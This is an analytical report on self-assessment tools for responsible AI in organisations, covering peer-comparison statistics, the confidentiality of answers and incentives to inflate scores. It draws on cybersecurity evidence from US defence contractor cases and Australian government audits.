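The usual 95% margin of error for an average is 1.96 times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of the number of organisations. For the 28 construction companies, that is 1.96 × 19 ÷ √28, or about 7 points either way. The margin is about 6 points for the 39 organisations in transport and utilities, 4 for the 97 with 100 to 249 employees, and 2 for the whole survey.

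The transport company can't tell whether it is above or below the average for its industry. The survey average for the industry is 38, but the true average could plausibly be from 32 to 44. The range may be a little narrower, because scores in transport varied less than in the survey as a whole. The company also can't tell whether it is really below the average for its size, although it scored one point less than the survey average for that group.

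The differences between industries may be mostly chance. Their averages run from 38 in transport to 47 in retail and in media and telecommunications, with a standard deviation of about 3.1 points. If all eight industries had the same true average, samples of these sizes would still produce a standard deviation of about 2.7. Fifth Quadrant's remark that transport lags furthest behind is correct for the survey, but it is weak evidence about transport companies in general.

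Grouping organisations by both industry and size makes each group more similar to the participant, but the averages become less reliable because each group is smaller. Eight industries and four size bands make 32 groups, with an average of 13 organisations each and a margin of error of about 10 points. If transport has the same mix of sizes as the survey, only about nine organisations share both the company's industry and its size. The margin for nine is 12 points, so if that group averaged 38, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 50, almost the whole "Developing" level.

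Descriptions of the Australian tool differ on which peers a participant is compared with. The government's page, *Discover your responsible AI maturity*, refers to both industry and size, while Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025 Executive Summary* (2025) mentions only industry peers. A participant should find out whether the tool compares by industry and size separately or together, because a group matched on both could be very small.

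Kovrr sells software that puts a financial figure on AI risk. Its *Benchmarking AI Risk When Peers Disclose Nothing* (2026) recommends stating how the owner chose the peers, how many there are and how old the data is, and giving a range instead of a single figure. A line such as "transport and utilities: 38, likely range 32 to 44, 39 organisations, April to May 2025" would be enough, and would stop a board from treating a two-point difference as good or bad news.

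### Reading a rank

Even an exact rank can mislead, especially when the whole field is weak. Survey respondents averaged 8 out of 20 for Safety and Resilience, so a company can be above average with less than half the available points. A company without processes to catch drift is in the majority, but its recruitment model can still deteriorate and reject applicants as a result.

A fixed standard, like the recommended score of 5 in the US review, avoids this problem. A company using an AI benchmark could set its own minimum by listing the practices it considers essential for each system and checking for them whatever its rank. For the recruitment system, these might be testing for bias, monitoring for drift, and letting rejected applicants challenge the decision.

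Peers can also face different risks. Fifth Quadrant divided the survey's 351 current AI users into four risk groups by counting how many of ten high-risk uses, including recruitment, AI agents and personalised pricing, each organisation had. Average scores rose from 34 in the lowest-risk group to 58 in the highest. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years averaged 54, and the rest averaged 42. Both differences are larger than the nine points between the highest- and lowest-scoring industries or the seven between the smallest and largest organisations. Industry and size are easy to ask about, but they seem to be poorer guides to what a similar organisation would score than risk group and years of AI use. Some of these effects overlap, since organisations that use more AI also tend to have used it for longer.

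Fifth Quadrant's risk groups also have a weakness, because they are based on the number of high-risk uses. The transport company's recruitment system counts as one such use, or two if it also counts as predictive analytics, and its chatbot isn't on the list. This puts the company in the "very low" or "low" risk group, where the averages are 34 and 40, even though it uses AI to help decide who gets a job. Kovrr argues that the amount of AI activity in a company doesn't show how exposed it is. In its example, a company with AI in a dozen internal processes that handle nothing sensitive is less exposed than a company with a single model making lending decisions. Kovrr has a commercial reason to prefer its own risk calculations to surveys, but the example is convincing. The transport company would learn more by comparing itself with five other employers that use AI to select applicants than with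 39 assorted transport companies and utilities.

Other organisations' inflation, the amount by which their scores exceed what a competent outside check would give, is harder to spot. Suppose the transport company answers honestly and scores 40, and that an outside check would give its nine peers these scores:

20, 26, 30, 34, 38, 43, 48, 55, 66

The peers' average is 40, and the company ranks fifth out of ten. Now suppose that the peers with 26, 30, 34 and 38 each report 12 points too many, which takes about five or six practices marked "implemented" that they haven't started. The reported scores are then:

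20, 38, 42, 46, 50, 43, 48, 55, 66

The average rises to 45 and the company drops to eighth. Its board now sees it as five points below average and near the bottom of its group, although nothing has changed at any of the ten organisations. Using the median wouldn't help, because it rises even more, from 38 to 46.

If all ten organisations, including the transport company, had added 12 points, every rank would have stayed the same and only the scores and levels would have been wrong. Uneven inflation also distorts the ranks, placing the organisations that answer most carefully lower than they should be. A larger sample of 4,000 peers would shrink the margin of error to less than a point, but the average would still be too high by however much the peers overstated their scores.

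Of the comparisons it considers usable, Kovrr gives the least weight to survey figures on how many organisations have a practice. It thinks these figures can show whether a company is unusual, but not whether the company is exposed. It considers a company's own record over time the cleanest comparison, because the participant is the same each year. That is right as long as the same people also answer the same questions about the same systems.

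### Who sees the answers

A completed questionnaire shows which safety and resilience practices a company lacks, so whether the company answers honestly depends partly on who keeps the answers and what they may do with them.

Fifth Quadrant's terms mostly protect individuals rather than companies. In the privacy policy in its *Collection Statement*, Fifth Quadrant promises to report answers only in aggregate form that doesn't identify the respondent personally, and not to use identifiable information for advertising or direct marketing. But the policy takes its definition of personal information from Australia's Privacy Act, which covers information about individuals, and an answer such as "Our company does not monitor its chatbot" is not about an individual. The policy also states that it is "not legally binding on Fifth Quadrant in any way", although respondents keep their rights under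 the Act and any contract.

The terms differ in Fifth Quadrant's *Collection Statement* (2025), which likewise promises to use information only for research and not to sell or market products to respondents, but allows the firm to share identifiable information with clients for research. A careful company would ask whether these terms or the marketing terms on the Index's home page apply to the self-assessment, and whether the National AI Centre, as the sponsor, can see individual companies' answers.

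The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, at Santa Clara University in California, promises to use only aggregated data for the benchmarks in its *Responsible AI Assessment & Benchmark for Venture Capital and AI Companies* and to let each company decide whether to share its own result. A start-up may still find it hard to refuse an investor who asks to see its result. GSMA's tool lets operators export their answers, reload them later and delete them by resetting the assessment.

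Salespeople can use the answers to find customers. A company that admits it has no monitoring is an obvious customer for monitoring software, and its respondent is the right person to call. Some benchmark owners reserve the right to contact respondents for this purpose. Deloitte's *Survey Privacy Notice* (2026), for example, allows the consultancy to use respondents' personal information to promote its services. A company that wants help may not mind, but the possibility of sales calls gives the respondent a reason to use a general email address.

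The most valuable target for an attacker is the place where many organisations' answers are stored together. Between 23 and 26 January 2024, an intruder got into a US government system that held chemical facilities' surveys, assessments of their own vulnerabilities and site security plans. CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification* reports no evidence that the intruder took any data, all of which was encrypted, but the agency still had to warn the facilities that someone might have seen it. Answers about AI safety are usually much less specific than a plan showing the locations of alarms and fences, but they could still help a fraudster find companies that don't monitor their chatbots.

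Information can also leak without an attacker. Vanta, which makes compliance software, made a code change on 22 May 2025 that put some customers' data into other customers' accounts. Epling (2025) writes in *Root Cause Analysis (RCA) of Product Bug (Inc-868)* that the error affected fewer than 4% of customers and that the data could have included details of security vulnerabilities. Vanta learned of the error four days later, when a customer noticed unfamiliar data. A benchmark with peer comparison has to process every participant's answers to produce the figures it shows to others, so a similar mistake could reveal one company's answers to another.

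Even a system that works as intended can expose members of small groups. If a group has two members with an average of 55, the one that scored 40 can work out that the other scored 70. The minimum of five organisations in the US review prevents this calculation, but not others. Suppose a group of five has an average of 42 and a sixth organisation joins, raising the average to 45. The total has risen from 210 to 270, so anyone who knows which organisation joined can work out that it scored 60. Figures for single practices can reveal even more. If none of the organisations in a group has a plan for AI incidents, the published figure of 0% reveals that about all of them, whatever the minimum group size. An owner can reduce these risks by updating averages only once a year, rounding them, and withholding practice figures close to 0% or 100% for small groups.

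A company that doesn't want to submit its answers can still make most of the Australian comparison by calculating its score in a spreadsheet from the published rule and looking up the figures for its industry and size. It would miss only the tailored advice. But if the most cautious companies all did this, the tool's data would increasingly come from organisations that have little to hide or don't realise what they are revealing.

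## Why organisations score themselves too high

A score can be too high because the respondent is mistaken or because somebody wants a better result. Clearer questions help a respondent who misunderstood, but do little about one who knowingly gives a wrong answer. The score alone doesn't show which has happened. A respondent who marks a non-existent process as "implemented" may be lying, guessing or thinking of a different process.

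### Honest mistakes

Vague wording lets respondents score their own organisation generously. The transport company's respondent could defend any of three answers about its drift checks, and has little reason to choose the least flattering.

People far from the work sometimes score their organisation too low, but they probably score it too high more often. Senior staff hear about a new policy when it is launched, but seldom hear when people stop following it.

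Organisations may also mistake the policy for the control it describes. In the 2025 survey by Fifth Quadrant, 94% of organisations said they had AI standards or guidelines. Even among those at the "Emerging" level, 81% said so, although they had implemented only four or five of the 45 practices on average. A company can adopt ethics principles in one meeting, but monitoring a model takes data, staff time and somebody who will act on a warning. A respondent who remembers that the AI policy requires monitoring could easily mark monitoring as "implemented".

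Mistakes tend to raise a weak organisation's score even when they aren't biased upwards, because the organisation has more missing practices to claim wrongly than existing ones to overlook. Suppose a company has implemented 12 of the 45 practices and its respondent gets one answer in ten wrong, whether or not the practice exists. On average, the respondent overlooks 1.2 practices that exist and claims 3.3 that don't. The net gain of 2.1 practices adds nearly 5 points out of 100, leaving plans aside. A company with 33 practices would lose about as much at the same error rate.

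### Managers' ratings of their own firms

Overconfidence is another possible cause. Economists have tested how well managers know their own firms. The World Management Survey, an academic project, measures everyday management in factories, shops, hospitals and schools. An interviewer phones a middle manager, asks open questions for about 45 minutes and scores the answers from 1 to 5 against written criteria. The manager doesn't know the criteria, and the interviewer doesn't know how well the organisation performs.

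*Management Practice & Productivity* (Bloom, Dorgan et al., 2007) applied this method to more than 4,000 medium-sized manufacturers in Europe, the US and Asia. At the end of each interview, the interviewer asked the manager to rate the firm's overall management from 1 to 5, excluding the manager's own performance. These ratings were poorly correlated with both the interviewers' scores and the firms' results, in every region and in well-run and badly run firms alike. Higher interviewer scores were associated with higher productivity, sales growth and return on capital, so the managers' ratings seem to be the weaker measure.

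A poor correlation doesn't show that managers rate their firms too highly, though. Ratings scattered at random around the right average would be useless for telling good firms from bad ones, but they would not be too high overall. The managers also gave a single rating for the whole firm, which is a different task from answering 45 specific questions. In the US Census Bureau's factory survey, managers' answers to specific questions did correlate with productivity, so a self-completed checklist can be informative. However, that survey was compulsory, and the managers had no obvious use for a high score.

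*World Management Survey at 18* (Scur, Sadun and colleagues, 2021) explains why the project relies on interviews. Managers can't tell from an open question which answer would score well, so they are less able to say what they think the interviewer wants to hear. Trained interviewers assign the scores, so a manager's mood, tiredness or reading of a question affects the scores less. The project tries to interview managers who are senior enough to make decisions but still close to daily work.

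An interviewer using this approach might ask the transport company how it would find out that its recruitment system had begun rejecting good applicants. In the Australian format, the company instead reads what the desirable practice is and reports whether it has adopted it. Interviews are expensive for a free tool, however. Scur and colleagues put the usual cost at $300 to $500 each, so interviewing 250 organisations would cost $75,000 to $125,000.

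Overconfidence may also be worst where practices are weakest. *What Is CEO Overconfidence* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2021) describes a study in which overconfident chief executives tended to have less general ability. It links this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that less competent people overestimate themselves more, possibly because they lack the skill to notice their own mistakes. Similarly, a company that has never monitored its models has never seen one drift, so it may assume that they are stable.

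### The Australian "confidence gap"

Organisations in the 2025 survey gave themselves an average of 7.4 out of 10 for their capability "to design and build a responsible AI system". Their average score was 43 out of 100. The two figures measure different things, so reading 7.4 as 74 doesn't show that organisations overrated themselves by 31 points. A company may be capable of something it hasn't done. Many of the organisations also buy their AI from vendors and may never design or build a system.

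The scales also differ. A score of 100 requires all 45 practices, whereas respondents decide for themselves what deserves a 7. Fifth Quadrant itself labels an 8 inconsistently, as "moderately capable" on the question about capability and "high confidence" on a later question about performance.

Organisations' self-ratings also vary much less than their scores. Across the 2024 and 2025 surveys, "Emerging" organisations rated themselves between 6.5 and 6.8 on average, and "Leading" ones between 8.0 and 8.5. Their average scores in 2025 were 16 and 81 respectively. This pattern resembles the Dunning–Kruger effect, but it doesn't show that weak organisations are worse at judging themselves. If nearly every organisation rates itself around 7, the lowest scorers will have the largest gap between rating and score.

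Users of the online tool rated their ability to use AI responsibly at 5.9 out of 10 and scored 44 on average. The conversion that gives a gap of 31 points for the survey gives one of 15 points for these users, although Fifth Quadrant concludes that they "are not overstating their progress". The smaller gap doesn't show that they were more realistic than the survey's respondents, because they answered a question about using AI, not building it. They had also sought an assessment, perhaps because they already suspected a problem.

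Averages can't show whether organisations rate themselves accurately. If half the users had rated themselves three points too high and the other half three points too low, the average would still be 5.9, even though every rating was wrong. To test the claim, Fifth Quadrant would have to compare each organisation's rating with that organisation's score, and preferably with an outsider's assessment.

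Fifth Quadrant's press release *Australia launches first national Responsible AI Self-Assessment Tool* (2025) had drawn the opposite conclusion from the survey, announcing that many organisations "overestimate their capabilities". Its main evidence was the 35-point gap on human oversight, which shrinks to 21 points when the 58% who were confident are compared with the 37% who had mechanisms for human intervention.

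The 21-point gap means that at least 21% of organisations rated themselves 8 or more without having implemented a mechanism, since no more than 37% can have had both. Some may have had a reason. For example, a small company might consider its oversight excellent because any manager can switch off the chatbot, but not think of the off switch as a "mechanism".

Two of the other gaps also shrink on inspection:

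- **Contestability.** The release sets 57% confidence against the 30% of organisations that offer recourse to members of the public harmed by AI. But the rating question was about explaining decisions and letting people contest them, and 36% had a formal process for challenging decisions. That makes the gap 21 points, not 27.
- **Testing and monitoring.** The release gives 55% confidence, 33% implementation and a gap of 33 points. The difference is 22. The full Index also prints 33, and names testing and monitoring as one of the two areas with the largest gaps. With the correct figure, it falls behind accountability, data governance and contestability.

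The same survey allows a better comparison, which Fifth Quadrant doesn't make. 80% of organisations agreed that they had "a timely process in place" for people to challenge their AI systems, but only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI-driven decisions. A timely process need not be formal, and people tend to agree with statements put to them, but wording alone is unlikely to explain a 44-point difference. Among "Emerging" organisations, 69% agreed that they had a timely process, although no more than 19% had implemented any single practice on the survey's list.

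This suggests that organisations answer specific questions more cautiously than general ones, which supports using the 45-item checklist. The checklist score may still be inaccurate, because each of these comparisons is between two self-reports. An outside check might find that fewer than 36% had a working process.

Deliberate exaggeration probably explains little of the gap. The survey reports results only in aggregate, so respondents had nothing to gain by inflating their scores. But they all had significant influence over their organisation's AI strategy, so they were partly assessing their own work.

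### When inflating pays

Outside an anonymous survey, a high score may help an organisation win a contract, earn a badge for its website, calm a worried board or secure a manager's bonus. In the 2025 survey, 83% of organisations thought that a responsible approach to AI gave them at least a slight competitive advantage, so most have a reason to look responsible.

For someone who cares only about the payoff, inflating is worthwhile when:

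gain > chance of being caught × loss if caught

The right-hand side is the expected loss. The table applies the rule to three uses of the same questionnaire at the transport company, with invented dollar figures.

| Use of the score | Who gains | Gain | Chance of being caught | Loss if caught | Expected loss | Does inflating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private and anonymous | Nobody | 0 | 1% | 5,000 | 50 | No |
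| Shown to the board | A manager, through a bonus | 10,000 | 10% | 60,000 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Published to customers | The company, through new contracts | 200,000 | 20% | 1,500,000 | 300,000 | No |

When an organisation uses the tool privately, an inflated score only makes the advice worse. If the respondent falsely claims that the company monitors its chatbot, the tool has no basis for recommending monitoring.

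The board is easier to mislead, because directors rarely see the systems and may have no other source of information. The manager in the example gains $4,000 on average, and would still gain if the chance of being caught were anything below about 17%.

Publishing a score increases the gain from inflating it, but also lets customers, competitors and former employees see it, and they might expose a false claim. With a 20% chance of being caught, the company would lose more than it gained by inflating its score, but below about 13% it would come out ahead. A company that thinks customers will never check its score may therefore take the risk. US defence contractors face this choice in practice, because their cybersecurity scores can affect their access to contracts.

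The person who answers may also have different incentives from the company. Suppose a sales director would earn a $20,000 commission on the new contracts and lose $50,000 if caught inflating the score. At a 20% chance of being caught, the director's expected loss is $10,000, less than the commission, so the director gains from inflating the score even though the company loses $100,000 on average. A company that wants an honest published score shouldn't leave the answers to its sales team.

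Few people make this calculation, and many wouldn't lie whatever the payoff. Inflated scores also usually come from many small judgements rather than one bold lie. A respondent can resolve ten doubtful answers in the company's favour, each of them defensible, and nobody could prove dishonesty. Vague questions therefore cause honest mistakes and also make deliberate exaggeration harder to prove. Exaggerating plans is even safer, because an outsider can hardly disprove an intention.

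### Scores as targets, and reasons to score low

Suppose the board promises the manager a bonus for moving the company from "Developing" to "Implementing", which starts at 50 points. The company scores 39.8 and has neither implemented nor planned 20 practices. Under the published Australian rule, the manager could raise the score to 50.4 by declaring plans for seven of them (three in explainability, three in fairness and one in transparency), or to 62.5 by declaring plans for all 20. Declaring these plans would not change how the recruitment system treats applicants.

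This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people use it as a target. The manager needn't lie, since the company may sincerely intend to do all these things one day, but the bonus gives the manager a reason to write those intentions down. Maturity levels add to the problem, because going from 49 to 50 moves the company up a level and is worth much more to the manager than going from 44 to 45.

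Some people gain from a low score. A head of AI governance who wants $150,000 for monitoring software has a better case if the company looks weak on safety. A new manager may prefer a bad first result that they can blame on a predecessor. A manager whose bonus depends on improvement does best by scoring harshly in the first year and generously in the second, so that the company appears to have made rapid progress.

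Such motives may partly offset inflation, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel it out. Respondents are more often technology chiefs than heads of AI governance, and technology chiefs are more likely to have bought or built the systems being scored, and so to look bad if the score is low. Before reading a score, a board should ask what the respondent stands to gain from a high or a low one.

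### The tool owner's incentives

The owner of a benchmark has its own reasons to prefer some results. A harsh tool loses users, because few volunteers would recommend an assessment that showed they had achieved almost nothing. Sponsors also want to see organisations taking part. But an owner that sells advice needs the tool to find some gaps, so its ideal result is encouraging enough to keep the participant interested and low enough to make help seem necessary.

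The Australian tool fits that description fairly well. Half credit for plans raises the scores of organisations that have done little, while an average of 44 still leaves plenty of room for improvement. After describing the lack of live safeguards, Fifth Quadrant invites readers to see how it helps organisations "move from commitment to control". None of this shows that the firm designed the scoring to win clients. Giving half credit has a legitimate purpose, and the lack of live safeguards is a real problem even if the firm profits from pointing it out.

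Both of the firm's conclusions about overconfidence also suited its interests. The press release that said organisations overestimate themselves launched a tool to help them find out where they stood. Fifth Quadrant later found that the tool's users were not overstating their progress, which makes the tool's results look trustworthy. The evidence is too weak to support either conclusion, but careless comparison is enough to explain why the firm drew them. Still, an owner's claims about the accuracy of its own tool deserve more caution than the figures themselves.

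Competition between benchmarks could make scoring more lenient. No law requires the transport company to use a particular benchmark, so it can try several and publish the most flattering result. If customers don't know how much scoring rules differ, benchmark owners with strict rules lose participants to more lenient ones. Independent auditors have a related conflict of interest, because the organisations they examine usually choose and pay them.

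## How self-reported scores compare with checked ones

No published study appears to have compared AI safety self-assessments with the results of outside checks. Fifth Quadrant relied on organisations' own answers, as did Reuel and colleagues. Few outside checks are available for comparison. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment of the leading AI developers, notes the lack of established precedents for assessing a company's risk culture or internal processes.

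The best available evidence comes from cybersecurity, where organisations have answered similar questionnaires for longer and outsiders have checked some of the answers. Ideally, researchers would choose organisations at random, collect their self-reported scores, and have outsiders score the same systems soon afterwards by the same rules. Nobody seems to have published such a study on AI or cybersecurity. The cybersecurity evidence consists of a few legal cases, some government audits and several surveys, mostly of US defence contractors.

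### The defence department's scoring method

Companies that handle sensitive unclassified information for the US military must meet 110 security requirements. Each company scores itself and enters the result in a government database. Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology, Version 1.2.1* (2020), a company starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it doesn't meet, depending on how much harm the gap could do. It loses 5 points for failing to limit access to authorised users, because that makes the other access controls ineffective. It loses 3 for failing to encrypt sensitive data on a mobile device, since the data on the main network isn't at risk, and 1 for reusing old user identifiers too soon.

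There are 44 requirements worth up to 5 points, 14 worth 3 and 51 worth 1, so the lowest possible score is:

110 − (44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1) = 110 − 313 = −203

The one remaining requirement, a written security plan for each system, has no points value because nobody can assess a contractor without it.

This method is much stricter than the Australian AI tool's. Plans for missing requirements earn nothing, and a contractor that has no such plans loses another 3 points. Half-finished work also earns nothing, except on the requirements for multi-factor authentication and encryption. But contractors may still count a requirement as met despite a "temporary deficiency" that they are fixing, and the method sets no time limit for the repair.

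The department ranks assessments at three levels, based on how much confidence it has in the result. It gives a contractor's self-assessment "Low" confidence because the contractor produced the score. For "Medium" confidence, trained department staff read the security plan and look for descriptions that don't meet the requirements. For "High" confidence, they also examine evidence that the contractor does what the plan describes, such as recent scan results or a demonstration of the login process.

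A High assessment begins with the contractor submitting its own score, so it produces both a self-reported and a checked score for the same company. A table of those pairs would show how often contractors overstate their scores and by how much. The department does not appear to have published such a table.

### Two contractors whose scores collapsed

Two pairs of scores are public because the government accused the contractors of fraud. The table also converts each score to a scale from 0 to 100, where −203 becomes 0 and 110 becomes 100.

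| | MORSECORP | LOGZONE |
|---|---|---|
| Score the company reported | 104 (January 2021) | 110 (October 2021) |
| Score after an outside check | −142 (July 2022) | −170 (February 2024) |
| Who checked | A consultant | Government assessors |
| Reported score, from 0 to 100 | 98 | 100 |
| Checked score, from 0 to 100 | 19 | 11 |
| Settlement | $4.6 million (2025) | $507,144 (June 2026) |
| Did the company accept the facts? | Yes | No admission of liability |

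According to the Justice Department's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the Massachusetts company, which worked for the Army and the Air Force, admitted that it had not fully implemented all the required controls at any time between January 2018 and February 2023. It also admitted that it didn't have a consolidated written security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported a score of 104. The scoring method depends on such plans.

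The company's first score might have been an honest mistake. But after the consultant told it that the true score was −142, the company left 104 in the government database for 11 months, and did not correct it until three months after receiving a subpoena. A company that learns its AI safety score is too high could do the same, and if the score is private, nobody outside the company would notice.

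A whistleblower brought the MORSECORP case under the False Claims Act, a US law against knowingly making false claims for government money. The Act allows private individuals to sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The whistleblower's share was $851,000, more than 18% of the settlement.

LOGZONE, an Alabama logistics company with two Navy contracts, reported a perfect score, according to DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations*. An honest mistake is harder to believe here, because a perfect score means claiming to meet all 110 requirements. A contractor that scores −170 has failed at least 76 of them, even if those include all the most heavily weighted ones. However, the Justice Department's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* describes the claims as allegations only, and no court has determined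 liability.

The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Not So Perfect* (2026) points out that neither the government's press release nor the settlement mentions a whistleblower. The firm thinks the gap between the two scores probably attracted the prosecutors' attention. LOGZONE agreed to pay back roughly three-quarters of the approximately $682,000 it had received under the contracts. That is a large loss to set against the gains from inflating a score, but it matters only to a company that expects someone to check.

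The gaps in scores may exaggerate the differences in actual security, for two reasons. The outside checks came 18 and 28 months after the companies reported their scores, and their systems may have changed by then. The scoring method also gives almost no credit for partial work, so a contractor that had half-implemented every requirement would score close to −203. Still, neither reason is enough to explain a fall from 100 to 11.

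These cases show how large a gap can be, but not how often gaps occur. Prosecutors have little reason to pursue a contractor that reported 90 and deserved 80, and none to pursue one that scored itself too low. They also bring few cases. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the defence department's internal watchdog, reported that it had supported five investigations of suspected false attestation since 2022. About 200,000 companies supply the department, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. Many of them, though, don't handle information that requires all 110 controls.

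### What larger samples show

Three-quarters of the 220 contractors that the department's assessment centre had assessed over three years, up to about 2022, had failed to implement the required controls and had to agree to fix the weaknesses. These figures come from John Ellis, then the centre's director, quoted in README's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*.

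The three-quarters figure counts contractors that fell short of the requirements, whether or not they had inflated their scores. If assessors gave two contractors a score of 60, and one had reported 60 and the other 110, both would count towards the figure, but only the second would have inflated its score. It is also unclear whether the 220 were typical of all contractors.

Ellis was worried about inflated scores. He told Federal News Network that companies "not really doing the things that they said" gave themselves and the government a false sense of security. He also described a company whose score rose from around −200 to a positive two-digit number after a review, so a bad result can lead a company to fix its problems.

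A better test would start from a range of self-reported scores. Inside Defense's *Pentagon agency to conduct contractor compliance survey based on NIST standard* reported that the assessment centre planned to do this with contractors that had given themselves high, middling and low scores. The assessors intended to read the contractors' security plans but not to check whether anyone followed them. They would therefore find contractors that had no plan, but miss any that had a good plan and ignored it. No results seem to be public.

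The Cyber AB, which accredits private assessors for the department, says the department already has "empirical evidence" that self-assessment doesn't work, even with the threat of prosecution. It may be right, but its assessors would lose business if the department relied on self-assessment. Publishing the pairs of scores from High assessments, without company names, would let others check the claim.

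There is better evidence on the mistakes honest contractors make. Sera-Brynn's *Reality check* (2019) analysed assessments the firm carried out on about 50 organisations between December 2017 and February 2019. On average, an organisation had fully implemented 39% of the requirements and partly implemented about 30%, and none had implemented all of them. These averages may not hold for other contractors, because Sera-Brynn sold assessments and its clients had come to it because they were already concerned. The firm thought relying on these clients made its figures too optimistic.

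Organisations can inflate their scores considerably without lying, by counting partly implemented requirements as met. An average organisation in this group that did so would claim to meet about 70% of the requirements, while an assessor would credit it with 39%. The transport company's occasional checks for drift raise the same problem.

Sera-Brynn's clients also misread questions. One requirement is to control "mobile code", software that a computer downloads and runs, such as a script on a web page. Many clients thought it referred to mobile devices. A company with strict rules for phones could have answered "yes" in good faith without controlling mobile code. In the sample, 87% of organisations had not implemented this control. The government's cybersecurity requirements come with a detailed assessment guide, and terms in AI questionnaires such as "drift" and "autonomous system" are at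 least as easy to misread.

### Contractors' confidence in their own scores

In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors for CyberSheath, which sells cybersecurity compliance services. The contractors' average self-reported score was +51, up from +33 a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of contractors with a score who were extremely or very confident in its accuracy fell from 89% to 65% (MeriTalk, 2026).

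CyberSheath sells help with compliance, so it benefits if contractors doubt their scores. Its chief executive used the survey results to argue for "objective, verifiable assurance", according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's paradox*. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the survey closely, but it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Only 67% of the contractors had submitted a score, so the confidence figure comes from about 200 companies and has a margin of error of about 7 points. A fall of 24 points is too large to put down to chance in samples of this size, but it doesn't show that the scores had become less accurate. At the time of the survey, the department still planned to start requiring outside assessments for many contractors in November 2026. It suspended that plan two months later, in July. Contractors who expected an assessor soon may have looked at their answers more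 critically, so the fall in confidence could be a sign of greater honesty.

The rise in scores has several possible explanations too. The average was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, then rose by 45 points in 2025. To gain 45 points, a contractor would have to put nine of the most heavily weighted requirements in place. Some contractors probably did so ahead of the outside assessments. Others may have scored themselves more generously, and the mix of companies in the survey may have changed. Self-reported scores can't show how much each contributed.

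The averages suggest that contractors do not routinely claim to be perfect. A score of +51 is 59 points short of the maximum, about the same as missing twelve of the most heavily weighted requirements. In each year from 2022 to 2024, the average score among contractors that had one was below zero. Many contractors are evidently willing to report serious weaknesses, even when their customer can see the result. Their scores may still be too high, but MORSECORP and LOGZONE are not typical of how contractors report.

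One figure in the survey comes closer to comparing what contractors believed with what assessors found. Among contractors that had already undergone a third-party assessment, 63% said they passed at the first attempt. The other 37% had presumably expected to pass, or they would have waited, and nearly all the contractors in this group had paid for outside help to prepare. This suggests that more than a third overestimated their readiness. But the figure doesn't measure score inflation, because a contractor could score itself almost correctly and still fail on a few requirements.

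Kiteworks, which also sells compliance products, got very different results on confidence when it surveyed 273 contractors in July 2026, in the days after the suspension. 96% were confident that their score would withstand review, but only 60% had a current score in the government database, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Kiteworks Report Finds CMMC Readiness Gap Among Defense Contractors* (2026). So at least 36% were confident without a current score on file.

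The wording probably explains part of the difference between 65% and 96%. CyberSheath's figure includes only people who were "extremely" or "very" confident, while the Kiteworks figure may also include milder confidence. The contractors in the Kiteworks survey had also just learned that outside review was less imminent, so claiming confidence carried less risk. Confidence that can vary this much between two surveys in the same summer is a poor guide to accuracy, so a board will not learn much by asking its AI respondent whether they are confident in a score.

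### Australian government agencies

Australian federal agencies assess their own cybersecurity in a format closer to that of the AI tools. They rate themselves at one of four maturity levels, the first three of which are "Ad hoc", "Developing" and "Managing", according to the Australian National Audit Office. Auditors then ask some agencies for evidence.

In the audit for 2020–21, five of 18 agencies had rated themselves at "Managing", the level the government required. Only one of the five had appropriate evidence for its rating, iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reported. A year later, only two of 19 agencies claimed that level, and both could support the claim, according to HR Career's *Cyber immaturity revealed*.

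In the two audits together, the evidence supported three of the seven claims. These audits are a better comparison than the defence cases because the auditors didn't select agencies for suspected fraud, but seven claims are too few for a reliable rate. An agency may also have a control that it didn't document, so a lack of evidence doesn't prove that its rating was too high. The drop from five claims in the first audit to two in the second might mean that the first audit made agencies more cautious, or that the auditors looked at different agencies.

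The auditors were also testing claims to a higher level than most agencies said they had reached, and high scores are the most likely to be inflated. If an organisation gives itself the highest possible score and is wrong, it can only have been too generous. On an AI benchmark, anyone with time for only a few checks should therefore start with organisations in the "Leading" level.

Two causes of error in the Australian audits have nothing to do with dishonesty. The first is a difference in scope. iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms* explained that the second audit focused on the protection of finance and personnel applications, but most agencies had assessed their systems or networks as a whole without looking at the controls for those applications. An agency's answer can therefore be correct for its network but wrong for its payroll software. The transport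 company has the same problem because it gave a single answer for two AI systems.

The second source of error is the questionnaire, because even careful respondents can't score themselves accurately if it describes the levels wrongly. The Australian National Audit Office found in an earlier audit, for 2017–18, that two of three agencies had assessed themselves accurately. But it warned that flaws in a government maturity model could lead agencies to overstate their compliance inadvertently.

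iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity* reports that the auditors came to believe agencies had a "persistent optimism bias", and that a parliamentary committee agreed and recommended outside assurance. The audits provide some evidence of this bias, but they cover small groups of agencies and don't show that most agencies overrate themselves in most years.

The evidence would be better if governments checked self-reported scores more often. In New South Wales, agencies report their cybersecurity maturity to a central office every year. That office was supposed to start auditing the reports in 2020–21, but iTnews' *Cyber Security NSW takes maturity assessments at face value* reported that the state's auditor-general later found it had not audited any. According to the Audit Office of New South Wales' *Cyber security insights 2025* (2025), 59% of reporting agencies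 still had no independent assurance of their answers.

### What should carry over to AI, and what may not

Honest mistakes should occur in AI self-assessments as well as defence ones, because they come from the format. Respondents with no financial motive to inflate their scores can still count half-finished work as complete, misunderstand terms or answer for the wrong system. The Australian AI tool may produce more of these mistakes, because its wording is vaguer than the defence questionnaire's.

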